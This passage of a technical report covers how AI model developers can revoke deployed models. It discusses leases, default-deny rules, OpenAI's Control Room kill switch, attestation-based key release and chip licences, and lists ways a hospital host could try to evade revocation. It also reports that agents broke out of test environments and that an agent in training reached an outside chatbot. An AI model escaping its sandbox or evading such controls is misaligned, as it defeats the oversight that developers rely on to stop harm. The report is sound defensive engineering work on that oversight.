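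A monotonic counter is a number stored in hardware that can only increase. It is useful where the runtime can't exchange nonces with the authority, for instance on a military machine with no outside connection. A technician could deliver a token numbered 812 on a USB stick. The runtime would accept the token only if the counter was below 812, and would then raise the counter to 812, so nobody could use the same token twice, even after restoring an old backup. The counter doesn't measure time, so the runtime still needs a clock to determine when the lease ends, unless the token grants a fixed number of requests or, as in some proposals for chip licences, a fixed amount of computation.

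The hardware also limits how often the counter can change. Petrie considers 2,000 write-once circuit elements enough for five years of daily permissions, but they would last less than two weeks if the runtime used one every ten minutes. Nonces work better for frequent renewals over a network.

Gray and Cheriton describe a form of renewal that takes fewer messages when many workstations share the same files. The server broadcasts one extension to all of them. Before it changes a file, it leaves that file out of the next broadcast and waits for the previous extension to expire. A developer could likewise publish a signed list of permitted hospitals every ten minutes instead of answering thousands of separate requests, and omit St Aldhelm's when it wants to revoke access. But the list contains no nonce from the hospital, so the runtime needs a trustworthy date to tell a fresh list from last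 month's.

### How long a revocation takes

These rules limit the revocation delay. Let L be the length of the lease and let ρ be the largest fraction by which the runtime's clock can run slow. In one real minute, the clock counts at least 1 − ρ minutes, so it counts off the whole lease in at most L/(1 − ρ) real minutes. The authority stops signing tokens when it decides to revoke, so the runtime must have requested its last valid token before that moment. The lease therefore ends at most L/(1 − ρ) after the decision.

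The runtime may then have a grace period g, during which it continues without a lease, and it needs some time w to finish or abandon its current work and wipe the key and the weights from memory. This gives

revocation delay ≤ L/(1 − ρ) + g + w

with g and w measured in real time. For a 60-minute lease, a five-minute grace period and one minute to finish, the limit is 66 minutes plus a small correction for the clock. A clock that loses one second in every 10,000 adds about a third of a second. If an administrator can make the clock run at half speed, ρ is 0.5 and the lease lasts two hours. If the administrator can stop the clock while the model runs, ρ is 1 and there is no limit at all.

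The actual delay is usually a little shorter. Since the runtime renews the lease every ten minutes, the lease has between 50 and 60 minutes left when renewal stops, or 55 on average. More frequent renewal doesn't lower the maximum delay, because the developer might revoke access just after the runtime has sent a request, but it does ensure that the hospital has close to a full hour left when an accident cuts the connection.

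The formula assumes that the authority checks the current list when it signs. If its copy may be s minutes old, it can renew a lease up to s minutes after the developer has revoked it, so s must be added to the limit. This delay is easy to overlook when a developer sets up several renewal servers for reliability, because a server that has lost contact with the others may not have received the revocation. Each server should therefore stop issuing tokens when its copy of the list becomes too old, which in effect gives the server a lease as well.

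The time w can also be longer than it looks if the runtime checks the lease only when a task begins, because w is then the length of the longest task. A discharge letter takes seconds to generate, but an AI agent may work for hours on a single task. The runtime should check the lease again before each new stretch of output and abandon unfinished work at a fixed deadline.

### How often the model stops by accident

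A shorter lease reduces the delay but makes accidental stops more common. Suppose outages that prevent renewal occur λ times a year and their lengths follow an exponential distribution with mean m. The chance that an outage lasts longer than L is then e^(−L/m). If the runtime renews often, the lease is almost full when an outage begins, so the expected number of false stops a year is about

λe^(−L/m)

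The following figures are invented. They are based on an assumed 12 outages a year, averaging 20 minutes each, and exclude the grace period and the time needed to reload the weights.

| Lease | Lease's share of the revocation delay, at most | False stops a year | Service lost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | About 1 minute | 11.4 | 3.8 hours |
| 10 minutes | About 10 minutes | 7.3 | 2.4 hours |
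| 60 minutes | About 60 minutes | 0.6 | 12 minutes |
| 120 minutes | About 120 minutes | 0.03 | Under a minute |

With a 1-minute lease, the hospital loses the model in almost every outage, but a 60-minute lease reduces this to about once every 20 months. Each extra 14 minutes of lease halves the number of false stops. If the runtime renews the 60-minute lease every ten minutes, the hospital loses the model about once every 15 months, because an outage can begin with as little as 50 minutes left on the lease.

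The last column assumes that outage lengths follow an exponential distribution, so an outage that has already outlasted the lease continues for another 20 minutes on average, however long the lease was. Long outages are more common in practice than this assumption implies. Under it, an interruption as long as the one at Let's Encrypt would happen about once in 150 years, but a broken cable or a failed update can easily take half a day to repair. The developer should check its record of long outages before it trusts the formula. If the fault is at the authority, one such outage can also stop every customer at once.

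The developer can use the same model to choose a lease length. Let F be the harm of one false stop, ν the number of genuine revocations a year, and D the harm of each extra minute of delay. The expected yearly harm is λFe^(−L/m) + νDL, and it is smallest when

L = m × ln(λF / (νDm))

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the developer revokes access once in ten years and that ten minutes of delay do as much harm as one false stop. The best lease is about 82 minutes. If one minute of delay does that much harm, the best lease falls to about 36 minutes. A tenfold increase in the danger shortens the lease by only 46 minutes, so the parties don't need to agree closely on how dangerous the model is. If a minute of delay does more than six times as much harm as a false stop, the formula no longer gives a positive length, and the runtime should ask for permission before every request.

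That last case is plausible for a model that attackers are using to break into other systems, but hardly for one that summarises patient records. A single lease length would therefore be wrong for many customers. Gray and Cheriton reached the same conclusion about files and suggested that the server choose a separate term for each file and each workstation.

### When renewal fails at night

The runtime at St Aldhelm's needs a rule for what to do when its lease has ended and its renewal request has gone unanswered. It can stop (default-deny), continue as before (fail-open), or perform only its most important tasks for a limited time (reduced service). The table compares these options during a two-hour network failure and after a revocation that the hospital tries to evade by closing its firewall.

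| Rule | Two-hour network failure | Evaded revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-open | Everything continues | The model runs indefinitely |
| Default-deny | Everything stops after 50 to 60 minutes, until the connection returns | The model stops within about an hour |
| Reduced service for four hours | Emergency summaries continue and discharge letters wait | The model writes emergency summaries for up to five hours |

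Fail-open keeps the hospital's service running when a renewal fails to arrive. But it has the same flaw as the browsers that ignored failed checks, because the developer cannot stop a host that blocks its messages. It suits a customer the developer trusts completely, though such a customer would obey a stop order anyway.

Default-deny sets a definite limit on how long the model can run without the developer's renewal, but the hospital bears the harm when renewal fails by accident. That harm may be small on an ordinary night, since doctors can read the records themselves, but it could be serious on a night with two doctors and thirty patients. The developer can reduce the risk by running several renewal servers in different places, but the hospital still depends on its own connection.

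Reduced service is attractive because most of the harm from a false stop comes from a few urgent tasks. But it also gives a host that evades revocation more time to use the model, so it needs a firm time limit and preferably a cap on the number of requests. Without a time limit, it would be fail-open with fewer features. If the runtime allows 30 emergency summaries an hour for four hours, the hospital can obtain at most 120 after its lease ends.

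How acceptable those 120 summaries are depends on the reason for the revocation. If version 3 leaves allergies out of discharge letters, a mode that writes no discharge letters may be safe. If the hospital broke its licence, four more hours do little harm. If an intruder has taken over the servers and is using the model to attack other hospitals, the developer wants no fallback. The developer can't send that instruction once the host has stopped communicating, so it has to choose the fallback rule with the worst case in mind and put it in each token beforehand.

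The hospital can do better by preparing a fallback. It could keep a smaller model with published weights, which needs no permission to run, or practise working without summaries. Either would make a false stop less harmful without letting a revoked model run any longer. A developer that insists on default-deny in an emergency department ought to require such a plan in the contract.

### OpenAI's Control Room

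OpenAI has built a default-deny system for its own research. It announced the system on 9 November 2026, after its agents had broken out of their test environments and into other organisations' computers earlier in the year. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central service that tracks every research job that uses a model, including training experiments, evaluations and data processing. The service can stop the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

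The system consists of the workload, which is the researcher's job; the inference engine, which runs the model on GPUs; and Control Room, a service that decides which jobs may continue. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) describes how a job passes through them. When a researcher starts the job, it registers with Control Room and receives an identifier, which it attaches to every request for output. Before the engine answers a request, it checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission. If a person or a monitoring system has ordered a stop, Control Room marks the identifier as stopped and the engine refuses the request. The researcher's code can keep running and sending requests, but it gets no more output from the model. According to Raj's *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026), a job in which the model acts as an agent must also be linked to an approved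 safety case, a documented argument that the work is safe enough to do.

OpenAI put the check in the engine because its research code is a poor place for a safety mechanism. Raj reports that many teams write this code and change it often, while the engines have a few uniform code paths. A stop therefore doesn't depend on bug-free experiment code or a cooperative researcher. St Aldhelm's should likewise put the lease in the runtime, not in the program doctors use to request a summary.

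The 35 seconds are the longest a job can keep making progress after Control Room receives an instruction. In a post quoted by The Indian Express, OpenAI attributes the delay to a caching layer it needs to handle the volume of requests. Caching means the system reuses recent answers instead of consulting the central service every time. If an engine may reuse a permission for half a minute, that permission is a short lease in the sense used by Gray and Cheriton, who invented leases to reduce this kind of traffic.

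OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero. It could check with the service on every request, which has the most overhead of the options in Gray and Cheriton's analysis. Or it could send stop notices to the caches and keep the short expiry time for caches that miss the notice. The second method would usually take effect almost instantly, but the guaranteed maximum delay would still be the expiry time.

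If Control Room goes down, whether from a fault or because someone has disabled it, the engines deny all requests until it is working again. CIOL, an Indian technology site, reports that this rule already applied to research on frontier models when OpenAI announced the system, and that the company expected to extend it to the remaining research within days. Control Room would have no control over an engine without the check, so OpenAI continuously searches for unauthorised engines. CIOL also reports that OpenAI has released no independent test results and no figures on how often it has used the system or how many false alarms have stopped a job.

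Control Room covers only research. Raj reports that the infrastructure behind OpenAI's public services is more centralised and already has tools for taking a model down. OpenAI also owns the machines Control Room runs on. It has to guard against intruders and the models themselves, but not against a customer who might replace the engine. A mistaken denial delays an experiment, whereas at St Aldhelm's it takes a tool away from doctors. Control Room is therefore evidence that a large developer considers default-deny practical under heavy traffic, but it doesn't test the harder problem of a lease on someone else's machine.

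Even within OpenAI, the 35 seconds are a small part of the time it takes to stop a dangerous job. According to OpenAI's August post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system surfaces something worrying. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. If each step takes the full time allowed, about an hour passes before the job stops, and Control Room's 35 seconds are 1% of it.

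The 30-minute rule applies default-deny to people by treating unresolved doubt as a reason to stop. Unlike a timer, the rule depends on someone acting. CIOL reports that in September 2026 an agent in training reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its network restrictions. The monitoring system raised an alert after about 12 minutes, and a reviewer acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run continued for about two and a half hours after the alert because staff were unsure whether the monitoring system should have stopped it automatically.

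An instant switch would have made almost no difference to that delay. Control Room might still have helped, because a monitoring system can now send it a stop instruction directly, without waiting for a person to decide. The response would be much faster, but some false alarms would cause unnecessary stops. The developer of the hospital's model faces the same choice. Shortening the lease from 60 minutes to 30 would barely benefit patients if the developer's staff take two days to agree that version 3 is unsafe.

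### Restarting after a stop

A system that stops safely can still fail when it restarts. OpenAI (2026) describes such a failure in a status report on an outage of 4 March 2026. A circuit breaker, a protective mechanism that halts an automated process, had paused part of the system that assigns computing capacity to models. During the pause, other software kept queuing changes based on increasingly outdated information. When the circuit breaker was released, the system carried out all the changes at once. This took several inference engines out of service together, and many requests failed or were slow for about 30 minutes. Engineers had to reassign the machines by hand.

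Leases create the same conditions as the circuit breaker, though it had nothing to do with revocation. When a renewal authority comes back after a long outage, every runtime whose lease has ended requests a token at the same moment. If the runtimes at 1,000 hospitals do this within a second, the authority may fail again. If each runtime first waits a random time of up to ten minutes, the authority receives fewer than two requests per second on average. Most customers can tolerate the delay, and the authority could serve emergency departments first.

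The requests that queue at each hospital while the model is off are a separate danger. Suppose the model has been off for two hours and 80 requests for discharge letters are waiting. Some patients have gone home with handwritten letters, and others have had new test results. A runtime that works through the queue would produce duplicates and letters based on old information. It should discard the waiting requests, or ask staff to confirm them, before it serves new ones. OpenAI said its planned repairs would similarly detect outdated information better and prevent queued actions from running in large batches after a long pause.

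The runtime also has to distinguish between a lease that lapsed because of a fault and one that the developer withdrew. After a fault, it can resume as soon as it has a valid token and has reloaded any weights it cleared. After a revocation, it shouldn't resume just because the connection returns. The authority's record of revocations must survive its own failures. Otherwise, an authority restored from an old backup could renew the lease of a hospital it had cut off the day before.

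After its security incidents, OpenAI took much longer to restart work than to stop it. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July, it paused the research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored limited, more secure code execution, then reviewed the workloads one by one. Some resumed under the new controls, while others needed further changes first. After the September incident, it again paused training its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October with the models disconnected from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian news report. A hospital can't wait weeks for such a review, so the developer should decide in advance which tests version 3 must pass before it may write discharge letters again, and who will sign the token.

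## Withholding the decryption key on a customer's hardware

The developer can deliver the weights encrypted and keep control of the key, to prevent an administrator at St Aldhelm's from loading them into a runtime that doesn't enforce leases. A key broker releases the key only after attestation confirms that the request comes from the approved runtime. To revoke access, the developer stops the broker from releasing the key.

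St Aldhelm's can back up the encrypted weights every night or send them to another hospital, but none of those copies will run without the key. The only decrypted weights are in memory that the hospital's administrators should not be able to read.

### Who supports this approach, and what they sell

Jaiswal (2026), in *How Can Enterprises Deploy Proprietary AI Models On-Premises Without Exposing Enterprise Data*, describes a deadlock between companies that can't send regulated data to an outside service and developers that don't want to expose their models. He works for Fortanix, which sells attestation and key services meant to resolve it. In October 2025, Fortanix (2025) announced a ready-made platform with NVIDIA for use on customers' own premises. It protects the keys with a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device for storing keys.

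NVIDIA argues that its design protects both sides' secrets and makes customers less dependent on services that charge by use. NVIDIA also benefits, because a hospital that runs the model itself instead of using a cloud service needs its own GPUs.

OPAQUE, another confidential-computing company, sells a platform that it says runs in public clouds, in private clouds and on customers' premises (OPAQUE, 2026). AMD and Intel make processors with the protected environments that such platforms need. Both worked with OPAQUE on TRACE, a format for recording what ran inside those environments. In the same announcement, Mahesh Wagh of AMD calls confidentiality a requirement for companies that use AI on their most sensitive work.

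Deepgram and SpaceXAI already deliver models this way, Deepgram with Fortanix's services and SpaceXAI on Dell systems with NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs. NVIDIA presents both as ways to keep weights secret. Secrecy is necessary for withdrawing the weights later, but not sufficient. The design paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic also concentrates on secrecy, covering the model's confidentiality during inference but not risks at other stages of the model's life, including insecure backups.

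All these companies benefit if people trust the protection. Their documents are good evidence of how the designs work, but weaker evidence of how well they would withstand a customer determined to keep the model.

### What the developer delivers

NVIDIA has published a reference design, last updated on 1 June 2026, for running proprietary models on customers' own virtual machines. Its trusted execution environment is a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor shields from the rest of the server. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* places the runtime and every other component that handles readable weights or patients' data inside this virtual machine.

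This virtual machine starts from a disk image that the developer builds. The image contains a stripped-down operating system, the runtime and a small program that collects attestation evidence. According to NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, the image allows no remote or interactive login, so the hospital's administrators can start the machine but can't work inside it. The encrypted weights can be included in the image, stored separately or sent over the network after the machine starts.

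As the virtual machine starts, the hardware and the startup software record measurements of the operating system, the drivers, the runtime and any settings that affect security. Each measurement is a cryptographic fingerprint, a short number that changes if anyone alters even one character of the software. An administrator who edits the runtime to skip its lease check therefore produces a different measurement.

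The design also keeps any temporary readable copy of the weights inside the protected machine, which deletes it at shutdown. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* specifies an in-memory file system for such copies. The nightly backup at St Aldhelm's would then copy only encrypted weights.

NVIDIA has a similar design for companies that run their software in containers, which are packages that hold a program and everything it needs. The design, described in NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, runs groups of containers inside small protected virtual machines, so customers don't have to rewrite their applications.

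### From the nonce to the key

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes nine steps. At St Aldhelm's they would go as follows:

1. The developer signs the disk image, encrypts the weights and writes the policy for releasing the key. It loads the key and the policy into a key service, which includes the key broker.
2. The hospital's IT department sets up the server and switches on the GPU's protected mode.
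3. It starts the virtual machine from the developer's image.
4. A checking service, the verifier, sends a nonce. Software inside the virtual machine collects signed evidence from the processor and the GPU, together with the measurements, and ties all of it to the nonce.
5. The verifier compares the evidence with the approved values and the policy.
6. The key broker confirms who is asking and what the verifier concluded.
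7. The broker sends the key into the virtual machine over a secure channel.
8. The runtime decrypts the weights inside protected memory.
9. The model starts answering the doctors' requests.

The verifier needs evidence from both the processor and the GPU. GPU evidence alone would show that the hospital has a genuine GPU in protected mode, but an administrator could connect that GPU to a modified runtime that saves the decrypted weights to disk. Intel, which runs its own verification service, considers combined evidence more secure than GPU evidence alone. Intel also warns that a nonce can expire while a slow service is still processing the request, and recommends that customers' software try again. A runtime that treated every delay as a refusal would stop the model unnecessarily.

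The verifier rejects old evidence, unfamiliar firmware or software, disabled security features and a GPU in the wrong state. It also rejects evidence that depends on a certificate the chip's manufacturer has revoked. NVIDIA, AMD or Intel could therefore prevent a server from obtaining the key even if the developer wanted the server to have it.

According to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, whoever operates the server (here, the hospital) can still turn it off, block its network or decline to start the virtual machine. This would be a weakness if the aim were to guarantee service, but it doesn't undermine revocation. The developer needs protection from a host that keeps the model running, and a hospital that cuts the power only stops the model sooner.

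NVIDIA's design does not try to protect against several threats, including flaws in the inference software and physical attacks on the hardware, which matter most when the host owns the building. Attestation proves that the approved software is running, but a bug in that software could still let someone extract the weights with a carefully written request. The developer has to review the software for such bugs before approving its measurement.

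### Maintenance can also withhold the key

Because the key depends on exact measurements, ordinary maintenance can make a server ineligible for it. If the hospital's IT department updates the server's firmware and restarts the machine before anyone has added the new firmware's measurement to the policy, the broker refuses to release the key and the model stays offline. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* therefore requires the operator to validate such updates, and to have the approved values changed, before the server requests a production key.

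In an emergency, the hospital can restart or replace the virtual machine to restore service, but under NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* it still gets no key or login. If the repair changes a measured component, the broker withholds the key until someone has reviewed, approved and registered the new measurement. A developer that serves emergency departments therefore needs staff who can do this at any hour.

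NVIDIA advises keeping the approved values for earlier images, so that a customer can go back if an update fails. But if an earlier image contains a faulty model, keeping its approval lets the hospital restart that model. The developer should separate approval of the runtime from access to the model by encrypting each version of the model with its own key. It can then retire the key to version 3 without affecting the approved runtime or version 2. It is also worth using separate keys for each customer, so that a key stolen from one hospital would not unlock the copies at the others.

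### Where the key broker sits

In the flow that NVIDIA describes, the key service is on the customer's premises. This lets St Aldhelm's restart its model when the outside connection is down. But to disable a key, the developer has to change the policy on a machine inside the hospital. The hospital can block that instruction with the same firewall rule that blocks a stop order, and the key service will go on releasing the key under the old policy. A key service on the host's premises can therefore keep the weights secret, but it doesn't give the developer a dependable way to revoke access to them.

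NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes a version of the design built with Fortanix, whose key service can run as a hosted service or under the customer's management. NVIDIA expects customers who manage their own production systems to run the key service too. It makes the developer responsible for the policy for the model's key, and the customer responsible for the infrastructure and its availability. If the key service is in the same building as the model, the customer can use its control of the network to keep the developer from controlling the policy.

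A developer could also put the broker in the hospital and give the broker itself a lease. The table compares the three arrangements.

| Key broker | How the developer revokes | Hospital closes its firewall | Connection fails by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the hospital | Refuses the next request | The hospital can't obtain the key again | The model can't restart until the connection returns |
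| Inside the hospital | Sends an instruction to disable the key | The broker keeps releasing the key | The model can restart |
| Inside, with its own lease | Stops renewing the broker's lease | The broker stops releasing the key when its lease ends | The model can restart until the lease ends |

The third arrangement suits a site with no outside connection. A technician could visit once a month with a signed, numbered token that lets the local broker work for another month. Revocation could then take up to a month, plus any time left on the permission the broker had already given the runtime. This is slow if someone is using the model in an attack, but it still limits the delay, which a stop order would not.

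The verifier checks the GPU's evidence against reference values that NVIDIA publishes, and NVIDIA tells disconnected sites to store a copy in advance. If the stored data expires, attestation fails and the broker withholds the key. This expiry resembles a slow lease, but it gives the developer little control because the hospital can fetch fresh data without the developer. A stored copy may also predate a recent revocation, so the verifier could accept a chip whose certificate the manufacturer has withdrawn.

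If the broker runs in the hospital's building, the hospital's own staff should not administer it. Anyone who can edit the broker's policy can approve the measurement of a runtime that writes the weights to disk, and the broker will then release the key to that runtime. NVIDIA's design gives control of the policy and the approved values to a separate key-release authority, which by default has no administrative access to the servers. But NVIDIA also lists a compromised administrator of the key service among the threats that the design doesn't cover.

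Like stop orders, a key service inside the hospital needs protection against rollback, because restoring an old backup could bring back a disabled key. A broker outside the hospital avoids this problem, since the hospital never has a copy of the broker to restore.

### A model that is already running

The broker's refusal takes effect only when a runtime next requests the key. A runtime that already has the decrypted weights in memory doesn't need the key again until it restarts, and the servers at St Aldhelm's might run for months without restarting.

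NVIDIA calls disabling a key in a crisis "emergency disablement" and defines its effect as stopping key release. It requires a documented authority for the decision, a record of what happened and a recovery procedure. In one test in NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests*, the developer disables a key. Decryption should then fail "during boot or startup", and the service should not run with stale access. The second requirement could be read to cover a model that is already serving, but the only failure the test specifies happens when the machine starts.

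If the key is disabled while the model is running, something else must make the runtime stop. The broker could send a stop order, but the hospital could block it. In the Fortanix version, the operators monitor regular attestation heartbeats to check whether the system is healthy. This would revoke access only if the runtime stopped whenever the heartbeats ceased.

Fortanix's service also issues a certificate to the virtual machine after it passes attestation. If that certificate expired, the hospital's other software might refuse to connect to the model. But the hospital controls that software and could configure it to accept an expired certificate. The check that stops the model therefore has to run inside the protected machine, where the hospital can't change it.

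The main problem with attestation is that it checks the runtime only once. A lease solves this by making the runtime stop, provided that the developer builds the lease check into the approved image. Without attestation, the host could replace the runtime to remove that check, but with it the host has no easy way to do so. If an administrator edits the runtime on disk, its measurement changes and the broker withholds the key at the next start. The administrator can't edit the running copy either, because it is in protected memory.

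When the lease ends, the runtime must overwrite both the key and the decrypted weights, including any parts of the weights in main memory or temporary files. Resetting the GPU is a further safeguard. On NVIDIA's H100, for example, switching the protected mode on or off requires a reset, which scrubs the GPU's memory.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026, OPAQUE released a proposed standard, the Weight Custody Manifest, that combines key release with renewal. The manifest is a signed file that accompanies a model's encrypted weights and specifies which software may unlock them. The release was a preview for developers and included a software toolkit and a set of tests. In Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, said that existing products protect the customer, whereas this one "protects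 the model from the customer".

Siddique explains the standard in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The manifest identifies the weights and contains a policy that lists the accepted measurements and the hardware evidence a runtime must supply. The builder (the developer) and the custodian, which runs the key-release service, both sign the policy.

The joint signature prevents the custodian from adding a modified runtime to the list without the developer's signature, and the developer from changing the agreed conditions without the custodian's. Revocation should not require both signatures, because a custodian that sided with the hospital could then block it. The custodian can always stop releasing the key, since it runs the broker. A hospital that acted as its own custodian would have the same power over the broker as it has in NVIDIA's on-premises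 arrangement.

A manifest can have valid signatures without being authoritative. St Aldhelm's could write its own manifest for version 3, list a runtime that ignores leases, and sign it with two keys of its own. The signatures would match the keys, so the broker needs a record, made beforehand, of which manifest to use. In Siddique's example, the broker stores the identity of the approved manifest and checks every request against it.

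The standard also ties the key to the runtime that requested it. Suppose an administrator sets up a fake runtime at St Aldhelm's and forwards the broker's nonce to a genuine one at another hospital. The genuine runtime produces valid evidence, which the administrator sends back to the broker. Without this protection, the broker might send the key to the fake runtime.

To prevent this, the genuine runtime creates a temporary pair of keys inside its protected environment and includes the public key in its evidence. If N is the nonce, m the measurement and P the public key, the hardware in effect signs

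(N, m, P)

and the broker replies with the model's key K encrypted so that only the private key matching P can open it. The administrator receives this reply but doesn't have the private key. Replacing P with another public key doesn't help either, because the hardware's signature would no longer match.

After the key is first released, the runtime must renew its authorisation within an interval that the deployment configures. Under this default-deny lease, a runtime that misses a renewal must stop serving and wipe the key. Siddique says each deployment needs a suitable source of time and must connect the renewal rule to the program that serves the model. He also warns that a change of status in the toolkit's Python code doesn't prove that the key has gone from a production machine's memory.

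If the approved runtime has a function for exporting readable weights, an administrator may be able to use it, and attestation will still confirm that the software is exactly what the parties agreed to. Even an ordinary feature, such as saving a copy after further training, could defeat the scheme. Any version that St Aldhelm's trains on its own records must therefore stay on the protected machine or be encrypted before it leaves.

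### What OPAQUE has tested

Siddique ran a small example with version 0.28.2 of the toolkit. The example created a manifest, signed it for both parties and sent the broker two requests, each with a fresh nonce. The broker released the key for the request with the approved measurement. It refused the other request, which had the measurement of a modified runtime, because that measurement wasn't on the list. The example used artificial evidence and a placeholder key, with no weights or protected hardware. It shows that the code applies the list correctly in these two cases.

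The public test suite has 91 cases in four levels, and the toolkit passed all of them:

| Level | Cases passed |
|---|---|
| First | 32 |
| Second | 37 |
| Third | 12 |
| Fourth | 10 |

The test cases cover the manifest's signatures, the decision to release a key, what the runtime must do after it receives the key, and the record of which models derive from others. Siddique calls the result a self-test, not an independent certification. The processor evidence in the suite traces back to synthetic root certificates made for testing, not to the manufacturers' own. The suite doesn't verify the cryptographic evidence from GPUs, although a large model's weights are in GPU memory most of the time.

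OPAQUE separately claims to have run the exchange on real hardware. Help Net Security reports that the company used an NVIDIA H100, and AMD and Intel servers hosted on Azure and Google Cloud. This is better evidence that the protocol works with real chips, but it comes from the company that designed the protocol. The cloud companies also had no reason to attack the servers, so the runs don't show what would happen if a hostile customer had physical control of the hardware.

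OPAQUE also says that two independent builds of the toolkit produced identical output across 5,948 files. Reproducible builds help outsiders confirm that a program came from the published source code, but they don't show whether that code clears the memory properly or refuses a renewal when it should.

Help Net Security notes that confirming the hardware requires a separate test on the machine where the builder plans to deploy the model. It adds that a valid signature looks the same whether it came from the chip or from an attacker using a key taken from the chip. OPAQUE acknowledges research on such attacks and doesn't claim to have solved the problem.

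### From first release to revocation at St Aldhelm's

Suppose the hospital's model uses a manifest of this kind, with a broker outside the hospital and a 60-minute lease. The developer encrypts version 3 with a key made for St Aldhelm's and approves the measurement of one runtime. The developer and the custodian both sign the manifest. The 140-gigabyte encrypted file can arrive on a portable drive, because a thief could not use it without the key.

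The IT department starts the two servers. Each sends its evidence, receives the key and decrypts the weights. From then on, the developer sees the measurements and the renewal requests but not the summaries.

One night the developer revokes version 3 because it omits drug allergies from its summaries. If the hospital cooperates, both servers receive a signed refusal at their next renewal, stop serving, and clear the weights and the key. Version 2 has its own key, which the broker will still release, so the hospital can load version 2 and resume producing summaries in a few minutes.

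If the hospital closes its firewall instead, it keeps version 3 only until the lease ends. It can't then start version 2, because that also requires contacting the broker. A hospital that obeys the revocation therefore gets its service back sooner than one that resists, which gives the night staff a good reason not to close the firewall.

An administrator who wants to keep using version 3 could try several other ways:

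| Attempt | Result |
|---|---|
| Restore last week's backup | The backup contains only encrypted weights |
| Load the file into vLLM | vLLM can't read it without the key |
| Remove the lease check from the runtime | The measurement changes and the broker refuses the key |
| Send last month's attestation evidence again | The old nonce doesn't match the new one |
| Forward evidence from another hospital | Only the other hospital's runtime can open the reply |
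| Turn back the server's clock before the lease ends | The model keeps running if the runtime relies on that clock, but not if it has a trusted one |

These results hold only if the hardware protects its secrets from someone who can open the server, the approved runtime cannot export the weights, and the runtime has cleared its memory as its code requires. The developer can infer the last condition from the measurement it approved, but cannot check it directly.

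After the developer fixes the fault, it encrypts version 4 with a new key, and both parties sign a manifest for it. The hospital installs the file, and its servers go through attestation again. The key to version 3 stays disabled, so the hospital can leave the old file on its disks, and the developer doesn't need a letter confirming that the hospital has erased it.

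## Licences enforced by the chip

An administrator who already has a readable copy of version 3 can load it into another runtime even if the key is withheld, because whoever administers a machine controls its software. Some researchers therefore propose putting the check in the processor, so that an AI chip cannot run without a current licence.

Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed chip-enforced licences in January 2024, as did Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND. James Petrie then worked out a detailed design, and in 2025 he and Aarne published a broader proposal with Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) recommends chip licences as part of a worldwide system for pausing dangerous training runs.

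Proponents of chip licences start from the fact that nobody can copy a chip the way they can copy a file. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, add that only a few companies can make advanced AI chips. They cite an estimate that high-end AI chips for data centres were less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so a rule for these chips would leave almost all other electronics unaffected. A chip licence could also stop a model from running after its unencrypted weights have leaked, which withholding a decryption key cannot do. But that would require a licence on every chip that could run the model.

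### How offline licensing works

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, describes a version of the scheme that a chip maker could deliver as a firmware update. Firmware is software stored on the chip itself, and it starts before anything the owner installs. A licence is a small file, signed by a regulator, that names one chip, carries a serial number and permits a fixed amount of work. The chip uses it as follows:

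1. The chip starts, confirms that its manufacturer signed the firmware, and looks in its local memory for an unused licence.
2. It checks that the licence names this chip, that the serial number is higher than any it has used before, and that the regulator's signature is genuine.
3. If no licence passes, the chip reports an error and refuses all computation.
4. If one passes, the chip permanently records the serial number and adds the permitted work to a meter.
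5. The meter counts down as the chip works. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

The serial number stops the owner from using a licence twice, and the chip's name stops the owner from sharing one licence among thousands of chips. Kulp and colleagues proposed a milder penalty than halting, in which a chip whose licence has run out falls back to 1% of its normal performance. At that speed, a summary that takes ten seconds at St Aldhelm's would take about 17 minutes. The model would be useless in an emergency, but the revocation would be incomplete because the model could still produce output.

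An owner could try to avoid the check by installing firmware from before the manufacturer added licensing. Petrie's defence is a monotonic counter that records the oldest version the chip may run. But if a signed version turns out to have a flaw, an owner who never installs the repair can exploit the flaw indefinitely. An owner with the right equipment could also tamper with the wires that feed the meter.

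NVIDIA's product brief for its H100 chip lists signed firmware and protection against reinstalling old versions, so Petrie concludes that existing chips could probably support the scheme. He couldn't determine how much secure memory they have left for recording used licences. He suggests it may be only tens or hundreds of bits, which would prevent the regulator from issuing small licences often. If each licence uses one bit, a chip with 100 spare bits would need licences lasting 18 days on average to work for five years.

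### Counting work instead of time

A lease that ends at a set time needs a clock that the host can't alter, whereas a chip can enforce a work allowance by counting its own operations. Turning back the server's clock doesn't change the count, and freezing the machine stops both the work and the count.

The chip doesn't need a network connection. The owner of a disconnected data centre can email the regulator a list of chips, receive the signed licences and carry them in on a USB stick.

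Suppose a regulator licenses a chip for 10<sup>21</sup> operations and the chip performs 10<sup>15</sup> a second. It can work for

10<sup>21</sup> / 10<sup>15</sup> = 10<sup>6</sup> seconds

or about 11.6 days. If it is idle three-quarters of the time, the same licence lasts about 46 days.

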